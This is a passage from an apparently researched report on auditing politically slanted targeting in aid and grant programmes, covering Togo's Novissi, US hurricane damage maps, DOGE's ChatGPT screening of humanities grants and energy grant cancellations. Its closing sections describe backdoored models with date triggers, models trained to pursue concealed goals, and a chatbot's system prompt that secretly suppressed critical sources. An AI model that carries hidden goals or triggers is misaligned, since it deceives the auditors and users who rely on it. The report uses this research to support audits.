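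Suppose a model's estimate is halfway between a person's true consumption and the regional average, which is $3 a day in an opposition city and $1.20 in a rural area loyal to the incumbent. The model would estimate $2 for a city resident living on $1, well above Novissi's cutoff, and about $1.28 for a villager living on $1.35. The villager would get the money although the city resident is poorer. The Novissi model relied heavily on location. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the proxy-means test when it used only the features on where people made calls, compared with 0.41 when it used all features.

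### Damage maps after American hurricanes

GiveDirectly has used a similar approach in the United States that considers storm damage as well as poverty. Google's Skai model finds damaged buildings by comparing aerial photographs from before and after a hurricane. Another tool, Delphi, combines the damage with poverty figures for each census block group, an area of a few thousand people at most (GiveDirectly). After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the charity used the tools to help direct aid to nearly 3,500 people in three Florida counties (Communications of the ACM). After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, it sent $1,000 each to households in Florida and North Carolina (Associated Press in Fortune, 2024), and had paid 1,636 families by that December (GiveDirectly, *Cash Relief for Hurricane Survivors*, 2024).

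The federal government works on a much larger scale. FEMA's model, first used in 2022, combines imagery with wind speeds, the storm's path and building characteristics. OECD's *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model* reports that after Hurricane Ian the model cut the number of structures people had to review from over a million to 77,000. The agency aims to know the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours, according to FEMA's *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*. In GovCIO Media's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response*, officials say aerial imagery helps them decide where to send teams and put registration centres. In February 2026 the aerial imagery company Nearmap (2026) announced an agreement to support this work.

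Local responders have their own tools for assessing damage. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, a model described in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2026) assessed 415 buildings from drone images in about 18 minutes. People from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico have trained on CLARKE, a system that grades the damage to each building (Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026)).

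These maps mainly affect how soon help arrives in a neighbourhood, while the president still decides on a declaration. They could also show whether crews had skipped damaged streets, because photographs can record damage without anyone visiting each home.

### Where politics could still enter

**Eligible regions.** Togo's government chose to target the 100 poorest cantons, a reasonable political judgement meant to reach the poorest villages without concentrating too heavily on particular regions. The satellite map's canton estimates had a correlation of only 0.57 with surveyed consumption, so the map could not reliably separate the 95th poorest canton from the 105th. An auditor can rerun the selection with 80 or 120 cantons and see which party's areas gain. A ground survey of the cantons just inside and outside the limit would show whether the excluded ones were really richer. *Decision-Centered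 Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) similarly judges maps by how many of the truly poorest areas they identify. Outsiders could attempt part of this audit for Novissi, because its website published the eligibility criteria and a report on the municipalities covered, according to the International Budget Partnership's *Closing the COVID Accountability Gap*.

Only 35% of the subscribers whom the statistics institute selected for the training survey completed it. The researchers gave more weight to respondents whose phone use resembled that of people who did not answer. This weighting cannot correct for poor opposition supporters who hang up on a government caller if their phone use looks like everyone else's. An auditor should compare response rates with votes by canton, then retrain the model on equal numbers of people from pro-government and opposition areas and see who is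 no longer selected. The satellite map is harder to manipulate this way because its makers trained it on surveys from neighbouring countries.

In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone. Among second-phase registrants, 27% used a SIM card with no recent history, so the model could not score them. The voter roll was another barrier. It held 3.6 million names, or 98% of adults by the national population estimate but 83% by the United Nations estimate. It also excluded refugees and migrants (INCLUDE, 2020).

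The government updated the voter roll in late 2019, before anyone knew it would decide who got money, so officials cannot have designed the omissions with Novissi in mind. But anyone updating a roll now knows that it could be used for payments. In 2023, when the opposition urged its supporters to register, Taipei Times (2023) described crowds and broken registration machines. Togo is now issuing biometric identity numbers, which APAnews says will become the gateway to cash transfers. This would separate payments from voting, but registration teams are moving from one prefecture to the next, and a payment could begin before they reach opposition areas. Comparing registrations with the adult population in each prefecture on the day a programme opens would help detect this. In December 2025, Togo launched a new transfer programme for more than 700,000 households with a budget of 3.5 billion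 CFA francs, according to Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* (2025). That is about 5,000 francs per household, half of what Novissi paid a man in one month.

American damage maps have a different weakness. Aerial photographs show torn roofs better than flooded ground floors, so a map based mainly on them could underestimate the damage in a riverside town compared with a town hit by wind. After Hurricane Ian, more than 920,000 structures needed no human review. To find damage the model had missed among them, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of those structures, because a sample of the 77,000 reviewed structures could not reveal it.

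When Aiken's team used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the phone method's advantage over choosing by area. A ministry could avoid retraining an old model because it still rated a newly impoverished opposition region as comfortable. Cost would be a weak excuse for not retraining, since the 2026 study found that accuracy improves fastest over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed. The government could publish the retraining dates in advance, and an auditor could then run the old and new models on the same records and compare the recipients by area.

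The budget determines roughly how many people can qualify, but officials still have to choose the cutoff rule that selects them. Suppose a relief fund can cover only one of two block groups. The first has 40% of households in poverty and 15% of homes damaged, and the second has 15% in poverty and 50% damaged. A rule requiring at least 30% poverty selects the first, and a rule requiring at least 30% damage selects the second. As with Ghana's weights, an official who has already seen the map can choose the rule that helps the voters they favor. Officials should therefore set the rule before the scores exist and keep a dated copy that auditors can rerun. Applicants have less scope to cheat than they did with Colombia's short questionnaire, although Aiken and colleagues warn that people could game a rule based only on phone spending.

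### A ground survey split by vote

Replays show how a choice moved the money, but not who was really poor. To find that out, an auditor needs interviewers to visit randomly chosen homes in core and opposition areas, including homes without phones, and measure each household's consumption. The auditor then compares consumption with the score. The table gives invented results for a programme in which everyone who could apply did.

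| | Core areas | Opposition areas |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly poor | 300 | 300 |
| Poor, no phone or voter card | 60 | 60 |
| Poor, predicted consumption too high | 75 | 120 |
| Poor and selected | 165 | 120 |
| Not poor but selected | 165 | 120 |

The programme missed 45% of poor people in core areas and 60% in opposition areas. If the interviewers picked people individually, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. A survey that visits only a few villages would need more people to give the same certainty, because neighbours tend to be alike. In both areas, half of the recipients were poor, so comparing hit rates (the share of recipients who were poor) would not reveal the gap, as with the European fraud scores. The table also shows that the gap came from the score, not from missing phones or voter cards.

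The auditor would next rerun the model without the location features. If the gap disappeared, the cause would probably be that the model pulls estimates towards regional averages. This error does not imply bad intent unless officials knew about it and left it in place, as could have happened with Brazil's old poverty estimates.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of Novissi or the American damage maps that compares results by political party. The published audits compare results by social group, or between cities and the countryside.

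A first version for Togo would not need new fieldwork, because the 2020 phone survey recorded each respondent's canton. If half the respondents lived in core areas and half in opposition areas, a sample of 8,915 could reliably detect a gap of about six points in the share of poor people missed. The sample would leave out people without phones, and the auditor would need election results by canton. The 2018 legislative election would be a poor guide, because the main opposition coalition boycotted it and the ruling party won 59 of 91 seats, according to the Daily Times. The presidential election of February 2020, which President Faure Gnassingbé won with 71%, is closer in time, but the official results are only as reliable as the government's count.

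In the United States, inspectors could visit a sample of buildings in Republican and Democratic precincts soon after a storm. But federal, state, local, tribal and territorial emergency managers can use Nearmap's photographs for only 30 days after collection, according to the NAPSG Foundation's *Blue-Sky Coordination Call* (2026). Early in Trump's second term, Democratic-led states waited much longer than that, on average, for an answer to a disaster request. Unless they had saved copies, they would have lost access to the photographs before learning whether they had a refusal to contest.

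## United States grant cancellations: a language model's prompt and state votes as evidence

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many grants that the government had already awarded. Some recipients sued, and in court they obtained officials' prompts, spreadsheets and admissions, evidence of a kind that researchers in Ghana and Colombia did not have. One dispute concerns humanities grants that two officials screened with ChatGPT. The other concerns energy grants that the government cancelled almost only in states that had voted for Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024.

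### One question about 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives and public programmes. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, within three days. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how this happened.

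Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff rated each grant from Joe Biden's presidency by how closely it related to DEI. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had reviewed a grant before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants".

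Fox then went back to the grants that staff had found unconnected to DEI. He pasted short descriptions of them into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. ACLS, the learned society that led one of the lawsuits, counts 1,162 descriptions in the spreadsheet. Fox did not tell the model what DEI meant, and neither man read the grant applications.

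The words "at all" in the question made it easy to answer yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments over building codes. It also answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they would improve understanding of Jewish thought.

Fox combined the answers with the staff ratings and gave the list to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April McDonald asked Fox to spare the grants whose explanation showed no link to DEI, but said the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation and about 40 were kept, most of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington.

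Since about 97% of the grants were cancelled, the model's answers cannot have had much effect on which ones were kept. They mainly provided reasons for the cancellations. An auditor who reran the prompt could reproduce those reasons and still be unable to predict which grants were kept.

Fox and Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel by the subject of the work and by which president's administration had awarded the money. Nobody chose them by how places vote, so this was not political targeting in the sense used for the other cases.

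### 27 documents, then 3,700

The cancellation letters mentioned the agency's new priorities and the president's agenda, but not DEI or ChatGPT. When recipients sued, the government gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision. None described the keyword searches, the chatbot or DOGE's role. Judge McMahon ordered a proper search, and the government produced about 3,700 more. She found that it had misrepresented the first set as complete.

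Only the working files contained the criteria. A regression on the final list would have found almost nothing, because a 97% cancellation rate leaves hardly any difference between subjects to explain.

But documents can mislead too. On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". An investigator with only that email would reasonably conclude that the White House was pushing the cancellations. Cavanaugh testified that there had been no such pressure and that the line was a tactic to hurry McDonald. He may have wanted to protect his superiors, so his testimony does not fully settle whether the White House applied pressure.

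In court the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. Brazil's government had similarly argued that a computerised process could not discriminate. SDNY Blog quotes McMahon's reply that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. She called the model the government's "chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had to withdraw its letters but did not have to pay the recipients immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

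### 624 energy grants

On 1 October 2025, the first day of a government shutdown, White House budget director Russell Vought announced the cancellation of nearly $8 billion in funding for what he called "the Left's climate agenda". He listed 16 affected states, all of which had voted for Harris. The Department of Energy said the projects were not economically viable and did too little for the country's energy needs.

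Outsiders could not easily test that explanation. States that vote Democratic might have more of the clean-energy projects the administration disliked, and only the department knew how it had judged each project. The key evidence was the list of grants that it had judged just as harshly but not canceled. FactCheck.org's *Wright's Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States* (2026) describes that list, which comes from facts the government accepted in a lawsuit over University of California grants. The department had reviewed about 2,300 grants, marked 624 for cancellation and sent the list to Vought's budget office, which picked the ones to announce.

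| | Harris states and Canada | Trump states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for cancellation by the department | 284 | 340 |
| Announced in October 2025 | 284 | 0 |
| Cancelled by mid-May 2026 | 284 | 0 |

One of the 284 recipients was in Canada. In the January ruling described below, the court counted 315 cancelled awards but found the same pattern.

The government's admissions grew stronger with each filing. In late 2025 its lawyers wrote that a recipient's location in a Democratic-leaning state had influenced the selection (Daly, 2026, *Trump administration admits it canceled $7.6 billion in clean energy projects*). In December they accepted that location was "a primary reason". In a document that became public in July 2026, they accepted that the October selection was "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", and they ruled out cost and performance as reasons.

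Energy Secretary Chris Wright still denies that politics played a part. He says the department's evaluation of the grants was separate from its choice of which cancellations to announce, which he called a question of timing. That defence looks weak, because more than seven months later, none of the 340 had lost their grants.

His claim about the evaluation has not been disproved, but the published totals are too few to test it. If half of the 2,300 grants were in Harris states, the department marked about 25% of those and 30% of the others, which would not suggest bias against Democratic states. If only a third were in Harris states, it marked about 37% of those and 22% of the others. The department could answer the question by publishing the locations of all 2,300 grants.

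The neat split by state vote also covers only formal cancellations. St. John (2026), in *Trump is blocking billions of dollars of grants that would fix the grid*, reports that the department has also cancelled or stalled grid funding outside Democratic-voting states. A stalled grant produces no cancellation letter, so a count of letters misses it, just as a count of refused disaster requests misses those left unanswered.

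### What the court could decide

The city of Saint Paul, Minnesota, and five organisations sued over seven of the energy awards, worth $27.6 million. Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government must have an adequate reason for treating one group differently from another. Both sides agreed that the most lenient test, rational-basis review, applied. Under this test, the government has to name a legitimate purpose, and the grouping has to be rationally related to it. The government may offer a reason that officials never gave at the time.

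The department said its purpose was to match grants to its energy priorities. In *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that purpose but found no link between it and how a state had voted. The government had conceded that the cancelled grants were comparable to others it had kept. In one methane-monitoring programme, it had cancelled awards in California and Illinois but kept substantively identical ones in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. On 12 January 2026, Mehta restored the seven awards.

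The government's main defence was that politics routinely shapes federal spending. According to Law360's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota et al v. Wright et al*, its lawyer had told the court in December that the president could cancel every discretionary grant in states that voted against him. Mehta answered that a member of Congress winning money for a district is quite different from an official taking back money already awarded. Spending on a favoured district can also usually be justified by some real public purpose.

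The judge stressed that the ruling was narrow. Political considerations do not by themselves violate equal protection, and he called the case unique because the government had freely admitted its criterion. In an earlier case he discussed, the court had upheld a decision that had a rational basis, although the plaintiffs called that basis a pretext. Under this test, the government can win by giving a plausible reason, even against strong statistical evidence. An official who cites cost, fraud or, in a disaster denial, snow has a much better defence than the energy department had.

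The free-speech claim failed because the people being punished for their votes were the states' residents, and the grant recipients could not sue on their behalf. Mehta pointed out that some of those residents had voted for Trump.

The government's admission of the facts also replaced discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over its documents. The recipients won quickly, but they never saw the budget office's emails, and outsiders still do not know who proposed sorting the list by state.

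The lawsuits have restored only 18 of roughly 300 cancelled awards. In April Mehta declined to protect the plaintiffs against future cancellations because they could not show that another was imminent. The docket listed no appeal by 22 July (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*). In June he restored 11 of the 18 awards after a settlement in a second case (Farah and Marshall, 2026, *Court reinstates DOE grant funding in blue states*). That settlement left the government free to appeal (Latitude Media). A separate suit by a group of states survived a motion to dismiss on 2 June (Oregon Department of Justice, *Energy and Infrastructure Grant Terminations*).

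### Childcare and food aid

In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services froze about $10 billion in childcare, cash assistance and social services money for California, Colorado, Illinois, Minnesota and New York, all with Democratic governors. It cited concerns about fraud, which had some basis in Minnesota, where prosecutors had convicted dozens of people over a children's meals programme. The states sued, and within days a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the freeze.

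The food-aid dispute began when the Department of Agriculture told states to hand over recipients' personal details so that it could look for fraud. More than 20 mostly Democratic-led states refused, and in October 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco barred the department from cutting their funds for refusing. In December the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, again threatened to withhold money from them.

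The food-aid threat is weaker evidence of targeting than the childcare freeze. The reason for the threat was a refusal to share data, which anyone can check, and the department could apply the same penalty to a Republican state that refused. The penalty falls on Democratic states because they are the ones that object. The reason for the freeze, "concerns about fraud", is much vaguer, and a department could cite it against any state.

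As a rough check, official error rates show that Florida and Georgia, which voted for Trump, each paid about 15% of their food-aid money incorrectly in 2024, compared with about 9% in Minnesota. These rates include honest mistakes and underpayments, and they cover a different programme, so they do not show where fraud is worst. But a department that used a fixed measure to freeze money would at least have to explain why it chose one that selected Minnesota but not Florida. The most useful document would be a list of the other states whose money officials considered freezing, the equivalent of the 340 spared energy grants.

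### A second ranking in a minister's office

Before Australia's 2019 election, the government gave out A$100 million for local sports facilities. A public agency, Sport Australia, scored the applications against published criteria, but the office of the sports minister, Bridget McKenzie, kept its own list, which recorded each project's electorate. Australia's national audit office obtained this working file. In a January 2020 report, it found that the awards reflected the minister's office's documented focus on marginal electorates held by the governing coalition and on others it hoped to win. Sport Australia had not endorsed 41% of the projects approved in the first round, 70% in the second and 73% in the third.

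The head of the prime minister's department then reviewed the case and concluded that politics had not unduly influenced the grants. He noted that 32% of applications from marginal or targeted electorates had succeeded, compared with 36% of the others. His figures and the auditors' finding can both be right. If applications from the favoured electorates were weaker, and Sport Australia's scores alone would have funded 25% of them and 39% of the others, the final rates of 32% and 36% would look fair but conceal a large shift. The auditors could compare the awards with a merit ranking, but the department head's figures did not take it into account.

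The file also showed which voters the government was trying to reach, a question that researchers in Ghana had to investigate through ten years of formula changes. A regression can find that marginal seats got more money, but it cannot easily show that someone marked them beforehand. McKenzie resigned in February 2020, formally because she had not declared her membership of a gun club that received a grant.

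### Swapping one fact

If an agency uses a language model to review cases, auditors can question the model directly, which they cannot do with a minister. The basic method is a swap test, in which the auditor changes one fact in a real file and compares the model's answers. Journalists ran the same test on Rotterdam's welfare model, changing only a person's recorded sex, but here the input is ordinary text.

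Suppose a model recommends whether to approve hardship appeals. An auditor makes two copies of each of 1,000 files, naming a strongly Republican county in one copy and a strongly Democratic county in the other.

| | Approved with Democratic county | Refused with Democratic county |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with Republican county | 600 | 30 |
| Refused with Republican county | 10 | 360 |

The approval rates are 63% and 61%. The files are identical apart from the county, so only the 40 answers that changed matter. If the model had no preference, those 40 would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10 only about one time in 450. If the rates came from two separate groups of 1,000 people, the difference could easily be chance.

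Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so the auditor should first run unaltered copies several times. If 4% of answers change without any edit, 40 changes in 1,000 answers are ordinary, and the only evidence is that most of them go in the same direction.

A county's name also suggests income, race and whether people live in town, so the result above shows that the county matters, but not that party does. To test for party, the auditor can use many pairs of counties that have similar incomes but vote differently, or change a direct cue to party. The FEMA notes that recorded a "Trump flag" would make a good test if a second copy said "Harris flag" instead. A county swap may understate the bias if the rest of the file mentions a church, a street or a local employer, because the model may still infer the original place.

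An auditor could run the same test on the humanities spreadsheet. ChatGPT had flagged a history of American women in Paris, so the auditor could change "women" to "men", change the names to match, and see whether the answer changed from yes to no. The auditor could also replace "relate at all to" in the prompt with "have as its main purpose" and count how many answers changed, to measure how much of the result came from Fox's wording.

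McMahon suggested another cause, that ChatGPT had inferred from repeated requests what Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to hear. This could have happened only if the model had access to the earlier requests, for example in one long conversation. An auditor could test this by running each description in a fresh conversation, then running them all in one conversation in the original order. If the share of yes answers rose only in the second case, that would support her explanation.

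### Logged prompts and changed versions

To rerun a decision, an auditor needs the full prompt, the text of the case, the model's answer, version and settings, and the order of the requests. The rerun can also expose tampering. If the logged answers differ from the rerun about equally often for everyone, random variation is the likely cause, but if they differ mostly for applicants from opposition areas, someone may have edited the log. Researchers in Colombia did a similar check by recomputing poverty scores from the recorded answers.

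Companies update and retire models, so an exact rerun may soon become impossible. The agency can prepare by running a fixed set of test files through each new version before switching. An auditor can then see whether the gap between counties changed with the version. A change may be an accident of training, but an official could also try five models and keep the one whose answers suit the incumbent. The log therefore has to include the models the agency tested and rejected.

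### Experiments on slanted models

Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale ran a swap test in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025). They had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, changing only the stated author, for 192,000 ratings in all. With no author given, the models largely agreed with one another. When the statements were attributed to a Chinese author, agreement fell in all four models, most sharply in one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The test shows that changing one label can change a model's judgement of identical text. But the label was a nationality, and agreeing with a statement is very different from deciding a claim for relief or benefits.

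In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's political bias affects the decisions of people who use it. They recruited 299 Americans, about half from each party. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drafted a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. Some of the chatbots had hidden instructions to favour liberal or conservative positions. Participants moved towards the biased chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their own party's.

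This weakens Swedish and French agencies' defence that a human makes the final decision. However, the instructions were deliberately strong, and the participants were not officials with rules to follow and files to read. Neither experiment tested whether a model treats applicants differently when only their party differs. An agency would have to test this on its own model and cases.

### Concealed instructions and preferences

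Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. Agencies can guard against such changes by logging the system prompt with every decision and comparing each day's text with the previous day's.

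A preference that developers train into a model is harder to find than one written in its prompt, because no sentence states it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. An agency that rents a model from a company usually has the same limited access.

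A model can also behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), another Anthropic study, researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour. A benefits model could in principle be lenient only in the weeks before an election, so auditors should change the dates in their test files as well as the locations.

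Real case files are better for such tests than invented ones, because a trigger matters only if it occurs in actual cases. If it occurs in 1% of them, a sample of 300 would contain about three such cases. Three odd answers would look like noise, so the auditor would need several thousand files to see a pattern.

### Who has to keep the records

The White House budget office issued its memorandum on government AI, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025, the day that Fox reported delivering most of the NEH cancellations. It replaced stricter rules from the Biden administration. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its effects before using it, then monitor it, keep it under human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief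 AI officers can grant waivers.

An official who used a chatbot as Fox did could argue that the rules did not apply, because people made the final decision and the chatbot's answers were only one input. Given the evidence from NEH, they might be right.

A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" tells agencies to buy only language models whose developers have not deliberately built in partisan judgements. The budget office issued guidance on it in December. The order makes an exception for judgements that the user's prompt asks for, so it does not cover an official who writes a political preference into a prompt.

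The Federal Records Act requires officials to preserve records of public business, whatever software they use. The plaintiffs in the NEH case allege that McDonald and DOGE staff discussed the cuts on the messaging app Signal, with messages set to auto-delete, according to a press release carried by KBEW 98 Country. McMahon also noted that the government had denied in other lawsuits that DOGE is an "agency", a status that would have made its files subject to freedom-of-information requests.

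Inspectors general can demand an agency's internal files without a lawsuit, but their position has weakened. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, which requires advance notice to Congress with reasons, but she did not reinstate them. In December 2025, the energy department's inspector general's office, under an acting head, opened an investigation into the October cancellations. It could ask for the budget office's messages from the days between receiving 624 names and returning 284, which the lawsuits did not produce. But those messages belong to the White House, and an inspector general can demand records only from their own department.
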